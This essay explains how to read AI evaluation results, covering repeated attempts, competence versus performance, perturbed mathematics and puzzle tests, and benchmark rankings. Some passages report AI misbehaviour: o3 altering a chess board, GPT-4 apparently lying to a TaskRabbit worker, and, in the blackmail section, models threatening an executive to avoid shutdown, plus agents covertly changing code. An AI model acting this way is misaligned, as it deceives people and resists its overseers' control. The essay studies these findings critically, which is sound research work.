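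The grader can also mistake something else for success. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which models played chess against a strong chess program and sometimes cheated by altering the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to interpret as anything but cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have played badly. Testers can guard against this by writing a strict definition before they see the results and having someone read the transcripts that count as successes.

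Even a perfect grader checks only what it receives. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about spaces that resemble a sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the accompanying papers present infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the others.

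The last danger is that the tester may help the model. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. They compare this to the case of Nim, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language in the 1970s. Terrace later found on video that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Publishing the whole transcript lets others look for such help, and running the test again without the suspected hint shows whether it mattered. If it did, researchers can still make the narrower claim that the model can do the task when someone suggests how.

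### One success in a hundred attempts

Testers often let a model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 0.02 and k = 100 this is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if 2% of attempts succeed | Chance of at least one success if 20% of attempts succeed |
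|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the two models look much alike, although one succeeds ten times as often as the other. More attempts make a demonstration more likely without changing how common the behaviour is. Suppose the household-goods company's assistant invents a discount in 2% of conversations. Testers who hold 100 conversations will probably see this at least once. If customers' conversations are like the testers', about 200 of the first 10,000 will include an invented discount.

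A 2% success rate can be useful if successes are easy to recognise. A mathematician with a proof checker can run the model 100 times and keep any proof that passes, which gives an 87% chance of getting at least one. The company has no such checker for refund disputes, and a customer won't read 100 replies to find the correct one.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with the same prompt may not be. Suppose 2% of wordings produce the invented discount every time and the other 98% never do. A tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100 wordings picked at random, the chance is 87% again.

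### Why failure doesn't show inability

A model with a 2% success rate still has a 13% chance of failing all 100 attempts. The larger problem is that showing a model can't do something requires showing that it fails under all conditions, and testers only ever try some of them.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the material may perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without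 competence, but forget that it can also perform badly despite having it. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a competence.

A model can fail a test because the task demands more than the ability being tested. To find out whether a model has learned English grammar, testers can ask it which of two sentences is better, or they can measure the probabilities it assigns to the words. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models and found that measuring probabilities generally gave similar or better results. Answering a question about a sentence takes a skill beyond grammar, so a wrong answer may reflect the lack of that skill.

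Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

A model may also fail because it has too little room to compute. Bowman notes that just telling a model to "think step by step" can make it succeed on whole categories of mathematics problems that it would otherwise fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation as often as the tester chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the ___ are too big. It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer,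 "glow sticks", with more.

The third obstacle is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A network could already contain a general method for this and still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised interfered until further training removed them.

The linguist Roni Katzir doubted in 2023 that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People who get lost in a long nested sentence can often work it out with more time or a pencil, which suggests that they knew the grammar but were limited by memory. Katzir saw no such separation in a language model. In his view, its errors are part of what it has learned, and it has no hidden competence that extra resources could reveal. This argument had some force against models that answered immediately, but it is much weaker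 now that models routinely do better when given more computation, without any further training. Hu and Levy also suggest that a model's competence could be the information in its word probabilities, as distinct from its replies to prompts. An existence claim doesn't depend on this debate, because a model that succeeds with one prompt and fails with another can still do the task under some conditions.

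The opposite risk is that a determined defender can blame every failure on some obstacle. In a dispute about analogies, models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, performance dropped, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Researchers can test that explanation by supplying the tool. If performance recovers, counting was the obstacle, and if it doesn't, the explanation fails. Grzankowski and colleagues give a sensible general rule: a failure counts against an ability unless some other explanation of it is at least as good.

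Failures are some evidence that a model lacks an ability once testers have made a serious effort at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring the ability out. But they show only that the testers tried hard and couldn't get the model to do it, and a better prompt could still succeed later.

### From one item to a kind of item

A single success can show that the assistant resolved one particular refund dispute in Portuguese. The claim that it can resolve refund disputes in Portuguese covers a whole class of disputes, so testing it requires a sample of them. Bowman warned in 2023 that one success is not strong evidence of a general ability, especially when someone picked the example for a demonstration. His example was a picture of a unicorn that GPT-4 produced by writing drawing instructions, although it had been trained without images.

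Picking which result to show makes a large difference. A model that can resolve one dispute in ten has a 10% chance of resolving a single dispute chosen at random. If its developer tries 50 such disputes, there is a 99.5% chance of at least one success to show the public.

The company would need disputes that differ in whatever might affect the result, such as the product, the reason for the complaint, and how formally the customer writes. As with the hard and easy names for food additives, the mix doesn't have to match what people meet in daily life. The assistant also doesn't have to resolve every dispute. People make systematic mistakes with probabilities, but as Grzankowski and colleagues observe, nobody concludes that people are incapable of reasoning about them. To report the result honestly, the company would give the share of varied disputes the assistant resolved and describe the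 ones it didn't.

OpenAI published a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, on the day it disproved the Hirsch conjecture. Kalai had organised online projects on both. The sunflower proof and the other results from that week make it hard to regard the Hirsch disproof as a one-off. But here too, a list of solved problems leaves out those the model made no progress on, so it can't show what share of open problems in the field such a model could solve.

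### Blackmail in an invented company

Safety researchers use existence claims to show that models can behave badly. The best-known case is a study of "agentic misalignment" that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. In one scenario, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair.

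Anthropic tested 16 models and reported that, "in at least some cases", models from all developers resorted to harmful behaviour when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. This summary, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, is an existence claim. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

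The study showed that these models can commit blackmail. This refuted any belief that safety training had made blackmail impossible for them, much as Harlow had refuted the hunger theory.

Each percentage is the share of runs in which a model resorted to blackmail in a scenario that Anthropic wrote. A rate of 96% means that the blackmail happened consistently under those conditions. It would match the real-world frequency only if agents were always in that situation, having just discovered an affair and their own impending shutdown. If one working session in a million were like that, and the model behaved as in the test, this kind of blackmail would occur in slightly less than one session in a million. Anthropic had no estimate of how common such sessions are and didn't claim one, and it labelled its chart "simulated blackmail rate". Jon Krohn described the scenario in his podcast notes,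 but his headline was that AI agents blackmail humans 96% of the time, and people repeat headlines without the notes.

A month later, Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't want. They separate capability, being able to do something, from propensity, tending to do it unprompted. In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can produce such behaviour but shows little about their propensity for it or how common it will be. Anthropic conceded in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

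Summerfield and colleagues also question how to interpret the behaviour. In many of these studies, the model receives one goal and then meets information pointing towards another. It wavers between them, which sounds sinister if the subject is its own shutdown. Summerfield's group suggests testing the same conflict with desserts, by telling a model to recommend one and then letting it find out that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result mostly shows how the model handles conflicting goals in a frightening scenario. This is a good criticism of the word "scheming", but it doesn't weaken the plainer claim that the models wrote blackmail messages.

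One defence of such demonstrations is that worst cases matter even when they are rare. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Nobody can tell whether the player cheated or made a mistake until it happens repeatedly. This argument is convincing against anecdotes such as the TaskRabbit story, but less convincing against a behaviour that appeared in 79% to 96% of runs, although whether that behaviour would appear in other scenarios remained untested. In 2026 Anthropic described four more failures in simulations, including agents that covertly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud. It said these were not real incidents and called them early warning signs.

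Another defence is that a capability for harm is dangerous whatever the propensity. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it creates a risk, but a smaller one, because people can give instructions to a model that reliably follows them. In a relevant test, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Wyatt Walls found that the self-preservation in Anthropic's scenario seemed to depend on a single line of the instructions, about the model's ability to go on pursuing its goals. Critics took this as a sign that the researchers had more or less prompted the result. Walls found it worrying because businesses will write plenty of careless instructions of their own. Both can be right, since the finding narrows the conditions under which the behaviour occurs, but estimating how often businesses create those conditions requires evidence about businesses.

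*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes getting more out of an artificial test by measuring how long it takes people to bring out the blackmail. Anthropic had already paid outsiders to try to extract information about dangerous weapons from its models. A behaviour that appears after five minutes of ordinary prompting is more concerning than one that takes an expert a month to bring out. The measure suits deliberate misuse best, since criminals would also be trying to get harmful behaviour from the model. It is a weaker guide to how often office workers will run into blackmail by accident, and the model may behave differently anyway if it recognises the test.

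## Theory tests: using contrived tasks to decide between explanations

A model that solves a school mathematics problem may have worked out the answer, or it may have seen the problem in training and be repeating the solution. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on new problems, though not to someone who only needs the answer to this one.

Ordinary problems, however many there are, are poor evidence here because both explanations predict the right answer. To tell the explanations apart, researchers go through four steps:

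1. They state each explanation precisely enough that it implies something about new tasks.
2. They look for a condition under which the explanations predict different results, even if it hardly ever occurs in use.
3. They build tasks that meet this condition and keep everything else the same.
4. They run the test and see which prediction fails.

Psychologists who study babies often use contrived tasks to decide between explanations. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help.

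In 2012 a second group, led by Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top but not in the other scene. Perhaps the infants liked the bouncing. To test this, Scarf's group made the circle bounce after the square had pushed it down. The infants chose the shape from the scene with the bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both scenes they split evenly.

### New names and figures in old problems

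*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with 50 combinations of new names and numbers, which made 5,000 questions. The steps of each solution stayed the same, so a model that computes the answer should do about as well as before, while a model that recalls the published solution should do worse.

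This catches a model that has memorized whole solutions, but not one that has memorized the usual steps and fills in new numbers. To catch the second kind, they added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

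The study covered 25 models. These are the scores of four of them:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and figures | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and figures changed, so it can't have depended much on stored answers to these questions. The irrelevant details lowered every model's accuracy, which fits the idea that the models were following familiar steps without checking whether they applied. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

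The test with irrelevant details assumes that a competent reader would ignore them. That seems right for the kiwis, but another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, and a person might do the same, reasonably assuming that the donation was meant to affect the answer.

The smaller drop, from new names and figures, is less well supported. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and treated the 100 original questions as a sample, as Yarkoni wanted psychologists to treat their materials. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. With only 100 questions, a gap like o1-preview's 3.3 points amounts to about three questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant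 under other statistical assumptions, though they don't think such testing adds much to their paper.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones. A model that computes its answers but struggles with large numbers would also do worse on the new questions, so both explanations predicted a drop. In four of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the size of the numbers.

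They then varied how the models had to answer. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b recovered when it had to list the given quantities first, so it may have been mixing up which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. These explanations are inferred from the models' answers, and the models were old and fairly small (under 30 billion parameters). But the results do show that one kind of failure can have several causes, even among similar models.

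Newer models still show some of the effect. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the recent models it tested did worse on the altered problems. Irrelevant details, however, are now much less of a problem for stronger models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, took the same 100 questions and added typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the originals right and did about as well on these versions, which is good evidence that it resists distraction. But Golsefid kept the original numbers, so a model that had memorised the answers could also have done well, and the result is only weak evidence that o4-mini calculates its answers.

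The same study found a failure that rewording the questions had not revealed. When a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. The instruction to give a number may have discouraged objections, but it can't be the whole explanation, because with the same prompt these models objected to more than 90% of the questions that left out essential information.

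### One rule in many wordings

Researchers who alter published problems inherit any oddities in the originals. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead generate every question from the rule that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Dan, Amy is in front of Dan. Each question describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people as a shuffled list of neighbouring pairs and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

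The model also gets a second version of each question, which describes the same line but turns some sentences round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". If a model applies the rule whatever the wording, it should get both versions right. If it relies on the wording, it may get only one right. No customer will ever ask about a line of 1,024 people, but the length makes the difference easy to see. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

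| People in line | Average accuracy | Both versions right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 10.5% |

Average accuracy is the share of pairs with both versions right plus half the share with only one right, so it doesn't show how often the two answers conflict. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, GPT-4.1 would get both right about 0.731 × 0.731 = 53% of the time. The actual figure is 56.8%, which is not much higher, so at this length a right answer to one version is weak evidence that the model can answer the other.

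Jiang and Zhai checked what caused the conflict. Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while turning them round lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first version from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all lengths. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Qwen3.5-27B did better with the new words, so they weren't simply harder.

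GPT-4.1 had to answer without reasoning first. Under the same condition, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the original versions right. At its highest reasoning setting, it got 99.9% right, and its two answers agreed 99.4% of the time. So the failures show only that the model applies the rule unreliably when it can't reason first, not that it lacks the rule. In a separate set with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting got only 65% on the second version. That set also presented the questions differently, so the extra length may not explain the lower score.

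Calling this a test of competence has two problems. First, a model can succeed without following the whole chain. Every question is about the two ends of the line, so a single sentence that places Amy in front of anyone is enough to show that she is at the front. Second, Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly throughout the family of problems, so a single slip is enough to fail. But linguists separated competence from performance so that slips need not count against what a speaker knows.

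A model can also appear to reason badly because it reached the limit testers usually set on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may produce. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B's finished answers were right at least 99.6% of the time. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, its accuracy was 87.0% on the original versions and 79.1% on the others. The same issue had been central to a much more heated debate a year earlier.

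### The puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

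A model that has learned to solve such puzzles in general should still manage with a few more disks, while one that depends on familiar examples should fail once the puzzle goes beyond them. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks, and near that point they also began to write less reasoning instead of more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving abilities.

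This argument resembles Harlow's in that it rejects a theory because the success it predicted did not occur. But the theory that the model can solve these puzzles in general predicts a correct list of moves only if the puzzle has a solution, the model has room to write it down, it tries to write it in full, and it makes almost no slips over hundreds of moves. Philosophers call these conditions auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false.

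How much a failure counts against the theory therefore depends on how sure we are of the test. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has the general ability to solve a puzzle, and a 90% chance that the test is sound. If the test is sound, a model passes exactly when it has the ability, and if it isn't, every model fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to 9%. If the test had only a 50% chance of being sound, that probability would drop to 33%. If the test were certainly unsound, it would stay at 50%, because the model would fail with or without the ability.

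Some of the original tests were unsound. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and their agent cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The study had included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible puzzles, but they note that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

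*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, so a longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find. The original study tested different models, though, and Gemini's successes don't show that those models could have done the same.

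### Output limits, slips and what remained

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks. The collapse came well before that, so the limit alone can't explain it. Lawsen argued that models cut their lists of moves short before reaching the limit, and one had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

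Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Such a move is an error, not a sign that the model was abbreviating its answer. Dellibarda Varela's team tested whether length was the obstacle by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position already reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks, in ten trials per size. This is fairly good evidence that length was not the only obstacle.

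When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several succeeded almost every time, although Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for firm statistics. But such programs are a standard textbook exercise, so a model could do just as well by recalling one as by working one out. This test therefore has the same weakness as the original GSM8K questions.

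Then there are slips. A solver that knows the method perfectly but occasionally writes down the wrong disk will fail most long puzzles, because a single wrong move spoils the solution. If slips are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% accuracy per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% accuracy per move |
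|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The 99% column looks like a collapse of reasoning at seven or eight disks, even though the solver is the same in every row. So a sharp drop in complete solutions is not, on its own, evidence that a model stops reasoning at a certain puzzle size.

A fixed rate of slips doesn't explain all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, and a fixed rate wouldn't depend on the number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its performance still collapsed. That rules out unlucky word choices as the cause, though a model without randomness can still make the same mistake every time.

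Later experiments are designed so that the disputed assumptions hold. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and, in one condition, shows the model only the current position and asks for a single move. A failure in that condition can't come from not knowing the strategy or from getting lost in a long record of earlier moves.

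The original study still supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Several reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a known procedure for a few hundred steps without tools, even when given the procedure. This is odd, since following a method should be easier than discovering it.

Auxiliary assumptions can also become an excuse, because someone who likes a theory can always blame the test. For example, Hamlin, the infant study's first author, argued in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's scenes had kept the infants from seeing what the circle was trying to do. The argument was plausible, but in 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. An objection to a test is most useful when someone can check it separately, as a mathematician can check whether six pairs can cross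 a river.

### From a mechanism to the company's customers

A well-controlled theory test supports a claim about how the tested models produce their answers under the tested conditions. Such a claim needs more evidence than a description of behaviour. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes models that seemed to have human-like moral preferences until other researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of those preferences. The description of the models' original answers was still accurate, but the reversals undermined the explanation that those answers came from moral principles.

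A right answer can come from an unintended rule. Mitchell and her colleagues gave models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules fitted the examples using features that the puzzles' designers had never considered.

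The word "reasoning" broadens the claim further. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that reasoning is a pattern of connected abilities, including continuing sequences, drawing deductions and planning, rather than any single task. Failure at the Tower of Hanoi is evidence about one part of that pattern. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

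A failure in some models also does not show what all language models can do. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that when experiments use small models as stand-ins for large ones, only further experiments at the larger scale can show whether the results carry over. Later models may differ too. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and the AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture seems to meet that definition.

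None of these experiments measures how often users run into a failure. A condition that is rare in benchmarks may be common in real use, or the reverse. Customers don't ask a shop about a line of 1,024 people, but they often mention irrelevant details, such as the aunt they bought a lamp for. The drop from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview doesn't show how much such details reduce accuracy in practice, because real ones may be easier to ignore than those that researchers invented to mislead.

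A supported theory can still be useful in deployment if the company knows enough about the conditions there. Suppose the test with the 11-day limit shows that the company's assistant tends to repeat what most shops do. The theory then predicts mistakes wherever the company's rules are unusual. If the assistant gets 40% of questions about unusual rules wrong, this causes errors in 0.8% of all answers when one customer question in 50 is about such a rule, and in 8% when one in five is. The theory test doesn't measure how often customers ask about these rules.

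The 40% may not carry over to the live assistant either. The company would have to check that the assistant receives the same policy text and has the same room to reason, which GPT-5.4's results show can matter a lot. Customers may also change the conditions, for example by quoting the 14-day rule.

The company can act on the theory before it knows any of these numbers. For example, it could add a note to every unusual rule in the policy saying that other shops do things differently. The note might fix the lamp problem but also make the assistant doubt ordinary rules it used to get right, so the company would still have to test the change on questions like those its customers ask.

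## Ranking claims: when the order of models survives a different set of items

A company choosing between two models only needs to know which will do better. Finding that out takes less information about customers' questions than estimating how often either model will fail.

A model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on each kind of item, and the weights are the shares of those kinds. The gap between two models is therefore a weighted average too:

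A's lead = sum over all kinds of: share of the kind × (A's score on it − B's score on it)

If A scores higher on every kind of item, no term in this sum can be negative, so A leads under any mix. This is the dominance condition, and anyone who establishes it can rank the models without knowing the mix.

When two models are each better on a different kind of item, their ranking depends on the mix of items in the test. Suppose model A gets 95% of simple requests and 40% of hard ones right, while model B gets 85% and 60%. A scores higher overall only if more than two-thirds of the requests are simple.

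| Share of simple requests | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Two thirds | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 80% | 84% | 80% |

A is 10 points better on simple requests and 20 points worse on hard ones, so the two models score the same overall when simple requests are twice as common as hard ones. A rough idea of the mix can still be enough to choose between them. If the company is confident that 75% to 95% of requests are simple, it should choose A, even though A's overall score could be anywhere from 81% to 92%.

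The dominance condition is only as reliable as the division of items into kinds. Model A might do better than model B on simple requests overall but worse on simple refund requests, so B could rank higher if simple refund requests became much more common.

Real models often change places in this way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted items from existing benchmarks by subject and tested 15 freely downloadable models on them. The order of 29.5% of the pairs of models reversed between science questions and questions about art and sport. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent, and 774 of its 1,235 queries were of one type. Weighting the types differently put another method first, even though no method's answers changed.

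### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The classic evidence that rankings can carry over comes from image recognition. Researchers had spent almost ten years improving their classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the classifiers might have become good only at those photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set. They took 10,000 photographs from the original source, Flickr, and from about the same period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

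The classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their order hardly changed. These are four of them:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

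The new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

With a rising line like this, the scores all change but their order is preserved. The two classifiers at the top did swap places, but they had been only 0.4 points apart. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest new photographs, so the drop probably came from slightly harder pictures. The old scores were good for choosing a classifier but badly underestimated its error rate on the new photographs.

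This was a fairly easy test, because the new set imitated the old one as closely as possible. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a harder one in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, made it as unlike ImageNet as they could, and trained the main classifier designs of the period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. But the researchers retrained each design on the new data, so the result may not hold for a company choosing among finished assistants, which may have been trained very differently.

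### How well rankings of language models agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0 means half the pairs agree, as expected by chance. The share of pairs that agree is (1 + tau)/2.

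In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 fairly small language models on 24 benchmarks. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of pairs of models kept their order. Benchmarks on similar subjects didn't agree much more, since tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55.

They suspected that some models had seen more material like a given test during training. So before testing the models on a benchmark, they trained every model further on the same practice questions from that benchmark. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means about 88% of model pairs were in the same order, and for the two mathematics benchmarks it rose to 0.84. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from uneven preparation rather than the choice of items.

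Whether a buyer should correct for uneven preparation depends on how it will use the model. A company that will train the model further on its own data should use the corrected order, because it wants the model with the most potential. A company that will use the model as it comes should use the uncorrected order, because uneven preparation will also affect the model's performance with customers.

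Agreement can be much higher. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared tests written in Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian with translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On Skolprov, a Swedish test, tau was 0.89 and the top five models were the same. On SwedishFacts, which asks about Sweden, tau was 0.51. Translated tests seem to rank models well on general school knowledge but poorly on local facts.

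Such agreement may only reflect that strong models tend to do well at everything, as *Gold vs. Translation* acknowledges. That doesn't undermine a ranking claim by itself, because general strength would also help with customers. It becomes a problem when the candidates are about equally strong. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard of 4,576 models and found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on the benchmark MATH and scores on MuSR, a reasoning test. Among 188 selected models, the correlation was −0.64. A buyer's shortlist usually looks more like the 188 than the 4,576, so agreement measured across all available models overstates how well a ranking will hold within the shortlist.

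Combining many benchmarks into one score doesn't remove the problem. The research group Epoch AI merges about 40 benchmarks into a single capability score, but says it is an over-simplification to assume that one number can capture what a model can do.

Model rankings vary most between safety tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Knowledge and reasoning tests ranked the models similarly, but correlations between tests of refusing harmful requests were often close to zero or negative. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. As in the example of simple and hard requests, which model handles requests best depends on how many are harmful.

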